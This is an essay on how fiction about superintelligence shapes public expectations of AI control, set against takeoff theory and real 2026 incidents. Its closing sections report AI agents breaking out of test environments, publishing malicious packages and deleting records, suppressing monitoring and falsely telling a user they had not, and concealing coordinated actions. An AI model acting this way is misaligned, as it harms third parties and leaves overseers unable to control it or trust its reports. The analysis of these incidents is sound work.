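# Superintelligence in fiction: how films and debate dramas shape public expectations about controlling advanced AI

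## Superintelligence, control and the debate drama

*Writing Doom*, a 2024 short film by the British filmmaker Suzy Shepherd, is set in the writers' room of a television show. The writers have been told to make an artificial superintelligence the next season's villain, and they have to work out what it would want and do. A newcomer with a PhD in machine learning explains, the others object, and their argument takes up the whole film.

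For about a century, films, plays and television episodes have shown machines that outthink their makers. They usually show a fight or an escape. Shepherd's *Writing Doom* belongs to a small and mostly recent group of works that instead show an argument about whether people could control a machine cleverer than themselves, and what they should do if they could not. Some of the people behind these works hope to change minds. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, gave *Writing Doom* the grand prize in a contest, *Superintelligence Imagined*, and had told entrants that the most important criterion was how well a work conveyed the risks. It is harder to establish whether such works do change minds, partly because people use the main terms in several senses.

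### Superintelligence and takeoff

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The contest brief defines it similarly, but adds that it could be one very powerful AI or many weaker ones working together. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) also allows for an AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity.

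Lawmakers have set a lower bar for superintelligence. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. Under the bill, a superintelligence must at least match human performance across most domains, be able to work alone for long stretches on broad objectives, and have the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly get round human control. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, also defines superintelligence as AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. But researchers usually call an AI that matches people at almost everything artificial general intelligence (AGI), and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI in roughly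 that way.

This matters for interpreting polls, because a person who supports a ban on superintelligence may be picturing a godlike machine or something closer to a very competent colleague. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition is also odd because it includes danger to humanity, so anyone who accepts it has already accepted that superintelligence would be dangerous.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and it may take days or decades. The argument for a short takeoff, as Amadori and colleagues explain it, is that once AI systems can do most of the work of building better AI systems, the skill of human researchers no longer limits progress. Even shortages of computing power might ease as the systems design better chips. If building the first successor takes a year and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, ten generations arrive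 in just under two years, rather than the ten years they would take at a constant pace. How hard it would be to control a superintelligence depends significantly on this speed, according to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). People can notice and correct mistakes during a takeoff that lasts decades, but they may not even notice them in one that lasts a few days.

### Alignment, control and existential risk

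Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct match what people intend. Bengio and colleagues point out that "people" can mean the developers, the users, a particular community or society as a whole, and these groups may want different things. Alignment is harder than it sounds even when only one person's intentions matter. For example, a parent might tell a child that no toys may be on the bedroom floor by dinner time, and the child might put them all under the duvet. The child has met the stated goal but hasn't tidied the room as the parent intended.

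An engineer who gives an AI a target that only approximates the real aim has the same problem. Bengio and colleagues call it goal misspecification. The classical example is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A child who tidies a room by hiding the mess under the duvet does no harm, because the parent knows what a tidy room looks like and can lift the covers. People might not be able to check a superintelligence's work, or to stop it in time if they found a problem.

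Control means people's continued ability to limit, correct or shut down an AI. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, similarly describes loss of control as humans no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

Control and alignment are easy to confuse. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of legal personality for machines, treats them as separate questions. Control concerns whether humans could contain or deactivate a system more capable than themselves, and alignment concerns whether the system's goals would stay consistent with human values. An AI can be under control but misaligned, such as a hostile one in a sealed room with a working off switch. If nobody can switch off a benevolent AI, it is aligned but out of control, and everyone has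 to trust that it is benevolent. Characters in AI films tend to move between "Why not just turn it off?", a question about control, and "Why would it want to hurt anyone?", a question about alignment, without noticing the change, although a good answer to either leaves the other open.

The Senate bill sets a lower threshold for loss of control than Bengio and colleagues do. They use "loss of control scenario" only for cases in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The bill lists seven behaviours, any one of which is enough, including acting contrary to instructions and operating beyond the scope its operators intended. Read literally, that covers an office assistant program that ignores a request.

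*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on people rather than the machine. It defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the ability to keep setting and revising goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and parts or helpers whose own goals are sufficiently aligned with the main one. Any of these can fail partly or completely, so control comes in degrees. It also depends on whose control is considered and at what level. One group may keep control when another has lost it, and people may lose control over details while keeping it over the things that matter most. The paper concludes that people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, without any AI gaining control of anything.

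That notion is very broad, perhaps too broad for someone worried specifically about a machine that resists shutdown. But it draws attention to undramatic cases that a story about a machine seizing control leaves out, such as a society that relies on AI for so many decisions that nobody can take back control of them. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control need not be existential. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible, and adds that even the latter would not always end in extinction. People might survive but be marginal in a future they could no longer change, which would still be existential because humanity's prospects would be permanently lost.

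Keeping control doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect that the first state or company to build superintelligence will keep it under control and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" expect AI to advance about as fast and as far, but think nobody is on course to have the techniques for controlling it in time, so they expect extinction or permanent disempowerment. Other experts hold a "replacement doctrine", in which AI takes over much human work without overturning civilisation. Amadori and colleagues concede that the boundaries between the doctrines are blurry and that many experts hedge. Still, believers in dominance and believers in extinction agree on much apart from control, so a dramatist who wants two well-informed characters to disagree can have them disagree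 about control.

### Two forms of debate drama

A debate drama is a play, film or episode whose main action is an argument with an AI or over what to do about one. A thriller that includes only a brief argument between scientists does not qualify. Public debates between real experts do not qualify either, but they are a useful comparison because organisers sometimes poll the audience.

In one form of debate drama, people argue about an AI that may never speak. They might be a jury, a cabinet, a company board or a group of scriptwriters, as in *Writing Doom*, where the AI is only an idea for a plot. The audience weighs the reasons the characters give one another, so its judgment depends a lot on the casting and the script, including who gets the last word and whether the losing side has decent lines.

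In the other form, a person argues with the AI itself. Typically, the AI is confined to a computer with no outside connection and wants to get out, and the person it is talking to can release it. The audience has to judge the AI's honesty as well as its reasons. A persuasive plea may be a good case for release, but it also shows that the AI can talk people into things, which is a reason to keep it confined. This form also needs a voice or a face for the AI, and a human performance brings in feelings and motives that a real system might not have.

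A drama in which a tribunal cross-examines a machine and then argues over the verdict would belong to both forms. Arguments between people may do more to teach viewers the reasons on each side, while arguments with a machine may do more to shape their idea of what an AI is like. This is a guess, as few studies have directly tested debate dramas of either form.

### Four things a drama might change

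One of these works might affect a viewer with no particular interest in AI in several ways. She might be able to describe, step by step, how an AI could escape human control, which she could not do before. She might think such an escape more likely, and put the chance at 10% where she would have said 2%. She might be more worried, so that the thought bothers her and comes back. Or she might support a policy that she had no view on before, such as licences for large AI models, a treaty or a ban.

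Fiction about superintelligence can change how vividly viewers picture a machine takeover, how likely they think it is, how much they worry about it, or which policies they support, and any of these can change without the others. Viewers may picture a takeover vividly without thinking it more likely, because they know they have been watching fiction. They may worry more without changing their estimate, if they had never thought about the small chance of a takeover and can now picture it. Beliefs about likelihood also don't determine which policy someone supports. Two viewers may both become convinced that superintelligence is near, and one may want to ban it while the other wants her own country to build it first.

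Opinion studies unrelated to film give some reason to take these distinctions seriously. The PsyPost article *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* describes a comparison in which experts rated 71 AI scenarios as more likely, on average, than the public did, but saw less personal risk in them. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a survey across eight countries, recorded the feelings people expressed in their own words separately from whether they expected AI to be good for society, and found that neither fully accounted for the other.

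An experiment therefore needs a separate question for each outcome. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) illustrates this method, though its participants read texts rather than watching a drama. In one set of questions, answered before and after reading, they chose between the view that human doctors will still manage treatment better than AI in 10 to 20 years and the view that AI will be as good or better. Another set asked whether AI has a positive or negative impact on society. A participant could easily change her answer about doctors without changing her answer about society.

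Changes in people's attitudes may not change their behaviour. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) notes the well-documented gap between the two, but argues that attitudes are still worth studying because stated political views and published poll results can affect how others vote.

A work can also succeed artistically without changing any of the four outcomes. Shepherd said in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and “Writing Doom”* (2024) that she wanted the film to reward even viewers who left no more interested in AI than before. The goal in the contest brief, "awareness and engagement", does not quite match any of the four outcomes, and judges who voted on effectiveness were in practice estimating how other people would react. Any change that does occur may come from absorption in a single story, which psychologists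 call transportation, or from years of similar portrayals, which media researchers call cultivation.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Close reading can show what a work contains, such as who holds the off switch and which side has the better lines, but not how it affects the audience. The best evidence of cause comes from experiments that randomly assign people to watch the drama or something else and then compare their answers. Because chance alone decides who watches what, a large enough difference afterwards must come from the film. Researchers often report this difference as an effect size in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people's answers spread. However, many experiments use a short clip and ask questions minutes later, when answers may reflect only priming, meaning that the subject is at the front of viewers' minds and may not stay there. Surveys can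 measure how common a belief is in a country and whether keen viewers of science fiction hold it more often than others. They cannot easily establish that films caused the belief, since people who already fear machines may seek such films out. Interviews can reveal things that a questionnaire misses, such as how someone uses a film to explain a fear, but a few dozen conversations cannot yield a percentage for the public. Audience polls at live debates record opinions before and after an argument, but only among people who chose to attend, and usually without a comparison group that heard something else. Case records, meaning speeches, memos, letters and memoirs, can establish that a politician or campaigner mentioned a film, and occasionally that they watched it shortly before they acted, though seldom what they would have done without it.

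## How fiction shows machines escaping control

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which robots wipe out humanity. The title stands for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes artificial people out of synthetic flesh and sells them as cheap labour. A century later, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) wrote in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* that most shows about AI failure develop the theme of the *Terminator* series, in which a massive AI becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity.

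That describes perhaps three of the seven works in the table, which lists *R.U.R.* and six films. In the most recent, *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), spies hunt a rogue AI called the Entity. The seven aren't a representative sample, since most were included because they are widely known.

| Work | What the machine wants | How people lose control | Could anyone have stopped it? | How it ends |
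|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | To be master instead of servant | Governments arm the robots, and a scientist makes some of them more like people | Yes, for years, by closing the factory | The robots kill every human but one |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | To complete its mission, and apparently to stay switched on | HAL 9000, the ship's computer, runs everything on board, including life support | Yes, and one astronaut does | Four of the five crew die, and the survivor disconnects HAL |
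| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | To prevent war, as its makers asked | The US government gives it the nuclear missiles and seals it off from interference | Only before they switched it on | Colossus rules the world |
| *WarGames* (1983) | To win a war game | The military replaces its launch officers with a computer, and a teenager starts the game without knowing what it is | Yes, but not by unplugging it | The computer learns that nobody can win, and stops |
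| *The Terminator* (1984) and sequels | To survive | The military puts an AI, Skynet, in charge of strategic defence | Before it went online, though the sequels disagree | Nuclear war, which the heroes postpone or prevent depending on the film |
| *Her* (2013) | To learn, and to be close to people | Customers fall in love with AIs that outgrow them | Nobody tries | The AIs leave |
| *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) | To destroy most of humanity and survive in a vault | A government cyberweapon gets loose on the world's networks and takes over nuclear arsenals | Yes, with its original source code | The heroes trap it on a storage device |

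### Who gives the machine its power

In four of the seven works, a government arms the machine before anything goes wrong. *WarGames* opens with a surprise drill in which two officers in a missile silo get a launch order they believe is real, and one can't bring himself to turn his key. More than a fifth of crews fail the same test, so the military takes people out of the silos. The president in *Colossus* also prefers a machine, because fear and hatred can't cloud its decisions. The governments in *R.U.R.* just want cheap soldiers.

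Čapek explains most fully why nobody stops making the machines. The factory's directors can see that the robots are dangerous, but orders keep coming in and shareholders expect dividends. When the robots besiege them, the directors plan to bargain with the manuscript that explains how to make more robots, but they find that the manager's wife has burned it, hoping to end production. The robots win but can't reproduce without the manuscript, so they seem doomed too, until two of them fall in love in the last scene.

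Scott and Yampolskiy classify real and fictional AI failures partly by how much human intent lay behind them and how hard they would have been to prevent. They classify *Terminator* and *Colossus* the same way, as failures that mixed negligence with deliberate choice and could have been prevented only with great difficulty. They also trace both failures partly to the concept stage, when somebody should have asked whether the system was a good idea. The failure in *Colossus* seems easier to prevent than their label suggests, because the builders chose to make the system impossible to switch off. Scott and Yampolskiy treat the failure in *Her* as a design accident that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and they think it leaves most of the people involved better off.

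Fictional machines often start killing because people try to limit them. HAL lip-reads a conversation in which two astronauts agree to disconnect it if it proves faulty, and then turns on the crew. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the operators panic when Skynet becomes self-aware and try to shut it down. Skynet responds by launching missiles at Russia, knowing that the counterstrike will destroy its enemies at home. Colossus first fires a missile after the American and Soviet governments cut the line between it and Guardian, its Soviet counterpart. In *WarGames*, the systems in the silos are set up to launch if anyone unplugs the computer, because they would treat its silence as proof that an enemy had destroyed headquarters.

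*Her* has no struggle for control. Nobody controls Samantha, the AI that the lonely hero falls for, in a way that matters to the plot, and the company that sold her plays no part in the story. When she leaves, the hero has no more say than he would if a person left him.

### How common the hostile machine is

Seven famous works are too few to show how science fiction usually portrays robots. A larger set of 134 popular films, each with at least one robot, contains 108 distinct robots and AIs. Of these, 74 have humanoid bodies, and 68 of those 74 can interact with people at close to a human level. Sixty-three of the 74 are metal, counting those whose skin comes off at some point to show metal underneath, whereas real social robots mostly have plastic shells.

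Of the 59 robots that work as servants or assistants in these films, 49 are markedly loyal to their owners and only ten betray them. Films tend to make a robot either a wonderful friend or a violent enemy, but the friends seem slightly more common.

The 134 films include any popular film with a robot in it, so *Star Wars* counts because of R2-D2, although nobody in that story worries about controlling him. A film needed only a score above 5 out of 10 on IMDb to qualify, so "highly rated" would be an overstatement. Nearly all the films are in English and come from the United States or Western Europe, which leaves out almost all Japanese animation, and fewer than 6% date from before 1980. The loyalty figure covers servants and assistants, so it excludes robot soldiers built to kill. A robot that appears in several sequels counts once, however many people have seen it, so hostile machines could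 be a minority of film robots but a majority of the ones viewers remember.

Selective lists can easily exaggerate how often fictional machines turn against people. Falk (2020) argues in *Artificial Stupidity* that fear of superintelligence dominates the public imagination. One measure he gives is that the Marvel superhero films, in which AIs "continually threaten humanity", led the world box office for a decade. But his examples include Jarvis and Vision, who spend most of their time on screen helping the heroes.

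The table also differs from the larger set in that six of its seven machines are programs with no humanlike body of their own, although Skynet manufactures humanoid robots. Such robots may be typical of science fiction in general but less typical of stories about losing control of something cleverer than people, though seven hand-picked works are too few to be sure.

The philosopher Stephen Cave and the literary scholar Kanta Dihal looked at hopes as well as fears. Their 2019 survey covered 300 fictional and non-fictional works, and Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, applies its scheme to films. They found four hopes, each with a matching fear:

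- People hope for much longer lives, and fear losing their humanity in the process.
- They hope for a life without work, and fear becoming useless.
- They hope that machines will satisfy their desires, and fear that people will stop needing one another.
- They hope for power over others, and fear that the machines will turn on them.

In each pair, the hope tends to become its matching fear when people lose control of the machine. *Colossus* and the *Terminator* films belong to the pair about power, and *Her* to the pair about desire. *R.U.R.* belongs to two pairs. Its factory manager promises a world without toil, and the people who get it stop having children well before the robots revolt.

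### Hostile machines and indifferent ones

Safety researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly expect the danger to come from indifference rather than an uprising. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, reports that nearly all careful accounts of the subject reject the idea of an uprising because it assumes that a machine would spontaneously develop human traits such as hatred. Engineers who build a motorway over an anthill have nothing against the ants, and the sea mink, a North American animal that people hunted for its fur, went extinct although nobody set out to exterminate it.

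Eden's main example is the paperclip factory, which he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Well-meaning programmers build a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips, with no mention of people. More metal, energy and space always help it make more paperclips, and it is capable enough to get them. It converts first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories, and people die because they live on the raw material. Even a machine with a kinder goal could go wrong if its makers left out something important. An AI that was supposed to make people happy might conclude that the best plan was to keep everyone on hallucinogenic drugs.

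An indifferent machine might also have a reason to fight. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stop people from doing that, even if it doesn't fear death or want to rule. The argument works for almost any goal, because a machine can usually reach its goal more easily while it is running.

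This makes the line between Skynet and the paperclip machine less sharp than Eden suggests. He classes Skynet as malevolent, but it attacks when its operators try to unplug it, as the coffee argument would lead us to expect of a machine that could get away with it. The same logic might even explain why Skynet hunts the survivors, though it doesn't explain the film's gleeful images of skulls.

### Why drama favours malice, a face and a beatable opponent

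A good film about the paperclip machine would be hard to write. Audiences can follow and resent the choices of a villain who hates the hero, and that villain can lie, gloat or change their mind. But a machine taking the planet apart for its iron has no particular interest in the hero. The film would be closer to a disaster movie, and disaster movies usually add a human villain, such as the official who ignored the warnings.

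Screen actors and cameras also need something to look at. HAL has a red lens and a soft voice, and Samantha has the voice of Scarlett Johansson. The Entity has no body, so *The Final Reckoning* adds a human villain for Tom Cruise to fight. Machines that are given a face or voice tend to be given human feelings too. *Fiction meets fact*, a study of recent science-fiction films and series, notes how often they give humanoid robots and AI human-like emotions and intentions, in contrast with the technical problems that engineers of real machines are still working on.

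Audiences usually want people to win. A machine that planned far better than people would leave them no way to beat it, so scriptwriters have to provide one. HAL doesn't expect an astronaut to cross open space without a helmet to reach the emergency airlock. The computer in *WarGames* has a secret password and can learn from noughts and crosses that some games can't be won, and Skynet's enemies have a time machine. *Colossus* is unusual in giving people no way to beat its machine, which is in charge at the end.

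None of this requires anyone in the film business to hold a view about AI. The same pressures produce sharks with grudges.

### Do the plots mislead?

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, published an article in *Scientific American* called "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argued that people associate intelligence with the wish for power because humans, the cleverest species on Earth, have both. Humans descend from animals that had to compete to survive, and a drive to dominate helped some of them. AI didn't evolve that way, so Zador and LeCun saw no reason to expect it to want power unless somebody builds in the wish. They thought people should worry more about the harm that humans might do with AI, for example by making weapons.

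Falk calls the fear of a superhuman machine that escapes its makers "Frankenstein Syndrome". He accepts that superintelligence is possible but thinks the fascination with it distracts the public from the machines they already use, which do harm through stupidity. He borrows Immanuel Kant's idea of stupidity of judgement, which means having the right concepts but misapplying them. His example is an image-recognition program with 1,000 categories that will confidently assign any image to one of them, however absurd the result.

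Film images can also mislead people about what machines can do. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that pictures of robots threatening mankind are part of a climate in which people readily believe inflated claims about existing AI. Comparing a real fault to a film can make it seem like a joke. Scott and Yampolskiy write that when a robot with a smiley face stopped obeying astronauts on the International Space Station, the irresistible parallel with HAL obscured the real risk, a computer failure in a place where people depend on computers.

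Part of this criticism is now out of date. Falk was surely right that his image classifier would never rebel, but by 2026 AI agents were breaking into companies' servers, so a warning against overestimating them is no longer the obvious one.

The evolutionary argument has a different weakness, which is that the coffee robot doesn't need a drive to dominate. Russell made this point to LeCun in a public exchange online soon after the article appeared. LeCun replied, roughly, that somebody would have to be very stupid to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. So they disagreed less about what such a machine would do than about whether competent people would build one.

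In *Colossus*, a brilliant and careful designer, Forbin, builds a machine that escapes his control. Its makers asked it to prevent war, and it does so by threatening to kill anyone who disobeys it. It doesn't malfunction or come to hate anyone. This is goal misspecification, in which a machine pursues the goal it was given in a way its makers didn't intend. Scott and Yampolskiy group *Colossus* with *I, Robot* (2004), whose central AI has the same aim, and Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), whose robots protect people so thoroughly that nobody may do anything risky. HAL may belong in this group too. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of *2001*, HAL breaks down because its orders require it to report accurately to the crew and also to hide the purpose of the mission from them. The film doesn't make this explicit.

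Obedient machines that do terrible things are much older than cinema. Falk describes Talus, an iron man in Edmund Spenser's poem *The Faerie Queene* (1590–96), who serves the knight of justice and punishes lawbreakers without mercy or pause. Others have to stop him from levelling a city and from killing everyone in a country. The knight gets lazier about supervising him and eventually sends him out alone. Eden suggests *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* as a better fable than *Terminator*. In that story, the broom only does what the apprentice told it to.

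"Don't Fear the Terminator" is a fair criticism of the *Terminator* films but not of science fiction in general. Eden adds that critics often attack a film's plot as if it were the researchers' own argument, and that some have attributed such plots to writers who had explicitly rejected them.

### The incidents of 2026

On 22 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Some people called the date "Skynet Day". WTOP News' *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026) compared the break-in to Skynet and HAL, but noted that the Skynet of the films is not imminent. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

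The most detailed public account of such a case comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In September 2026 it assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. All four happened during hacking exercises, in which the model has to get into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden text. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

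Anthropic was most worried about Claude Mythos 5. The model found that it could finish the exercise by publishing malicious software on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and waiting for the target to install it. It spent much of the session trying to open an account, including looking for a phone number and for cryptocurrency to pay for one. When it succeeded, 15 outside machines installed the package. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms checking new packages, but one of them leaked its login details, which the model used to get into that firm's live database.

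In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 kept describing all this as a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same pieces of evidence one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had drawn that conclusion about 1% of the time. Evidence that only hinted the system was real didn't change what the model did either. Only a blunt statement that the server was live on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and recklessness, but Falk's term "stupidity of judgement" would also fit, since the model had the concepts and misapplied them.

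This most resembles the film *WarGames*. When the teenager asks the computer whether this is a game or real, it sees no difference and keeps hunting for genuine launch codes to finish the game. The other Claude incidents are somewhat similar. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, because the name resembled the fictional one, that attacking it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts and stopped when it realised they were real, but in most reruns from the same point it carried on.

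OpenAI's October account is closer to *2001*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* describes two coding agents that interfered with the software monitoring them. On 3 October, one suppressed automatic alerts to the security team because it had taken an earlier instruction not to send messages on the office chat program Slack to cover safety alerts too. The other, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, had removed a safety monitor while copying existing code, then told the user that it hadn't. Both incidents resemble a film plot, but HAL is protecting itself, and nobody knows whether these agents were. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the behaviour could be what it calls "benign" over-persistence, but has no satisfying explanation yet. It is now testing whether its models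 tend to evade monitoring.

Colossus and Guardian also have a partial real counterpart. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), some OpenAI agents collaborated in internal tests and some tried to conceal what they were doing. Anthropic, however, found that in each of its four cases a single copy of Claude worked alone and did not try to hide its actions.

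The real cases differ from the films most in motive. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise its testers had set, and no sign that any model had woken up or turned against people. This is much closer to the researchers' indifferent machine than to Skynet, although a model that answers questions about possible harm, and sometimes stops when it learns of it, isn't quite indifferent. The findings cover only these four incidents and depend partly on the models' own written reasoning, which Anthropic warns is an imperfect guide. In separate simulations in summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) looked for cases in which models from six developers would pursue motives of their own.

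People could also have stopped the real machines more easily than most of the fictional ones. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and its newer monitors reliably catch the same behaviour when researchers replay it. But a different kind of monitor, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage, would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

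There was also little to see in the real incidents. A columnist jokes in Gulf News' *Ever-smarter AI ‘breaks out’ in test* that the apocalypse is arriving "in the least cinematic way imaginable", through software updates and requests to change passwords. Hindustan Times' *Not Skynet — yet* reports that Claude models entered the systems of three companies between April and July, and that two of the companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

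## How fast fictional machines become powerful, and how fast real ones have

Skynet's rise in *Terminator 2* takes 25 days. The reprogrammed robot played by Arnold Schwarzenegger says that the system goes online on 4 August 1997, takes over strategic defence from human decision-makers and begins to learn "at a geometric rate". It becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on 29 August, and the war that kills three billion people begins the same day.

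"Geometric" means that Skynet's ability multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time, as savings do at compound interest. The robot never gives the factor, but if Skynet became a thousand times more capable in those 25 days, its ability doubled about every two and a half days (ten doublings make 1,024). The robot also doesn't explain why steady learning should end in a sudden awakening. Kyle Reese, the soldier from the future in the first *Terminator* film, is even vaguer. He has heard only that the defence computer "got smart" and decided humanity's fate "in a microsecond".

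*Colossus* gives no dates, but its machine seems to learn faster than Skynet. Colossus detects its Soviet counterpart while its makers are still celebrating the launch. Once the two machines are connected, they start with multiplication tables and soon reach mathematics that no human knows. Taking over the world takes longer, apparently weeks, because Colossus has to make people do things for it, such as installing cameras and building it a voice. Its control of the missiles, which it has from the first day, may matter more than its intelligence.

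Samantha in *Her* chooses her name by reading a book of baby names in two hundredths of a second, so she is superhuman at some things within a minute of starting up. But the story runs from beach weather to snow, so she probably takes months to outgrow the hero. By then she is talking to 8,316 people at once and is in love with 641 of them. She and other AIs have also written an upgrade that lets them run without matter, and the hero learns of it only after she goes offline to install it. HAL does not grow more powerful in this way. HAL says it became operational in January 1992, and it seems to have worked for years without an error.

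### The argument for a sudden jump

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking and later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, argued in 1965 that machines could become powerful very quickly. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design one better still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

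*Colossus* is the film that comes closest to this idea, because near the end the computer orders the construction of a larger machine that it has designed, whereas Skynet only learns.

Good's argument doesn't establish how long the process takes. If the first generation takes a year to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before, ten generations take just under two years. If each takes twice as long instead, because the easy improvements are made first, ten generations take 1,023 years. Eden notes that accounts of how long the resulting "singularity" would take range from a few hours to decades.

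Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of research on AI safety, and the economist Robin Hanson argued about how fast AI could become powerful in 2008 on Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could go from unimpressive to overwhelming in weeks or even hours. One of his comparisons was with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others, and whether the reaction keeps growing depends on *k*, the average number of further splits that each one causes. An AI's improvements to itself could work the same way. If each improvement leads to *k* more, one improvement leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … in total. For any *k* below 1 the sum is 1/(1 − *k*), which is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and about 1,667 when *k* is 0.9994. At 1.0006 the sum has no limit. So a very small improvement in a research program could turn a process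 that dies out into one that keeps growing.

He also pointed to human evolution. The human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and evolved from a similar design in a few million years, yet only humans have developed space travel. A modest change in design may therefore greatly increase ability. Software, unlike a brain, can also copy itself, run on faster hardware and rewrite its own code.

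Hanson also expected AI to speed up growth. Farming and then industry had each made the human economy grow very roughly a hundred times faster, and he thought another step of that size could have it doubling every week to a month. But he doubted that one machine or one team would race ahead of everyone else. He thought most useful ability consists of a vast number of small pieces of knowledge, which many people build up separately and firms copy and trade. Humans outdid chimpanzees largely because they could pass on what they learned, and even then the gains took many thousands of years to accumulate.

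The dispute was mainly about whether power would concentrate in one place, so "fast against gradual" is a slightly misleading label. One team might get far ahead if ability depends mostly on a few insights about design, but probably not if it depends mostly on accumulated content. Paul Christiano, another researcher on the gradual side, suggested in 2018 that a takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in a single year. World output now takes more than twenty years to double, so even his slow takeoff would be faster than any growth in economic history.

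According to Eden's summary, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts that superintelligence may come and that change is accelerating, but sees no reason to think this step more important than earlier leaps in complexity. Amadori and colleagues find a related view among adherents of the replacement doctrine, who expect slower progress.

### A steady climb and a sudden pass

Real AI models made what looks like a jump in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks and has models try to break into them. The hardest, Zero Energy, is a well-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the next generation succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra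 solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security staff were defending against them, and a configuration error let them reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

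Going from never to always doesn't mean that the underlying ability went from nothing to complete. An attack on a network is a chain of steps, and a model has to get through all of them. AISI's earlier and easier network, The Last Ones, has 32. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model has the same chance of success at each step and gets one try:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
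|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A small improvement at each step, from 90% to 98% success, can take a model from almost never finishing a long attack to finishing about half the time. Real attacks are more complicated, because models can retry and some steps are much harder than others. A single very hard step can also cause a sudden jump in success, since every model fails until one can do it.

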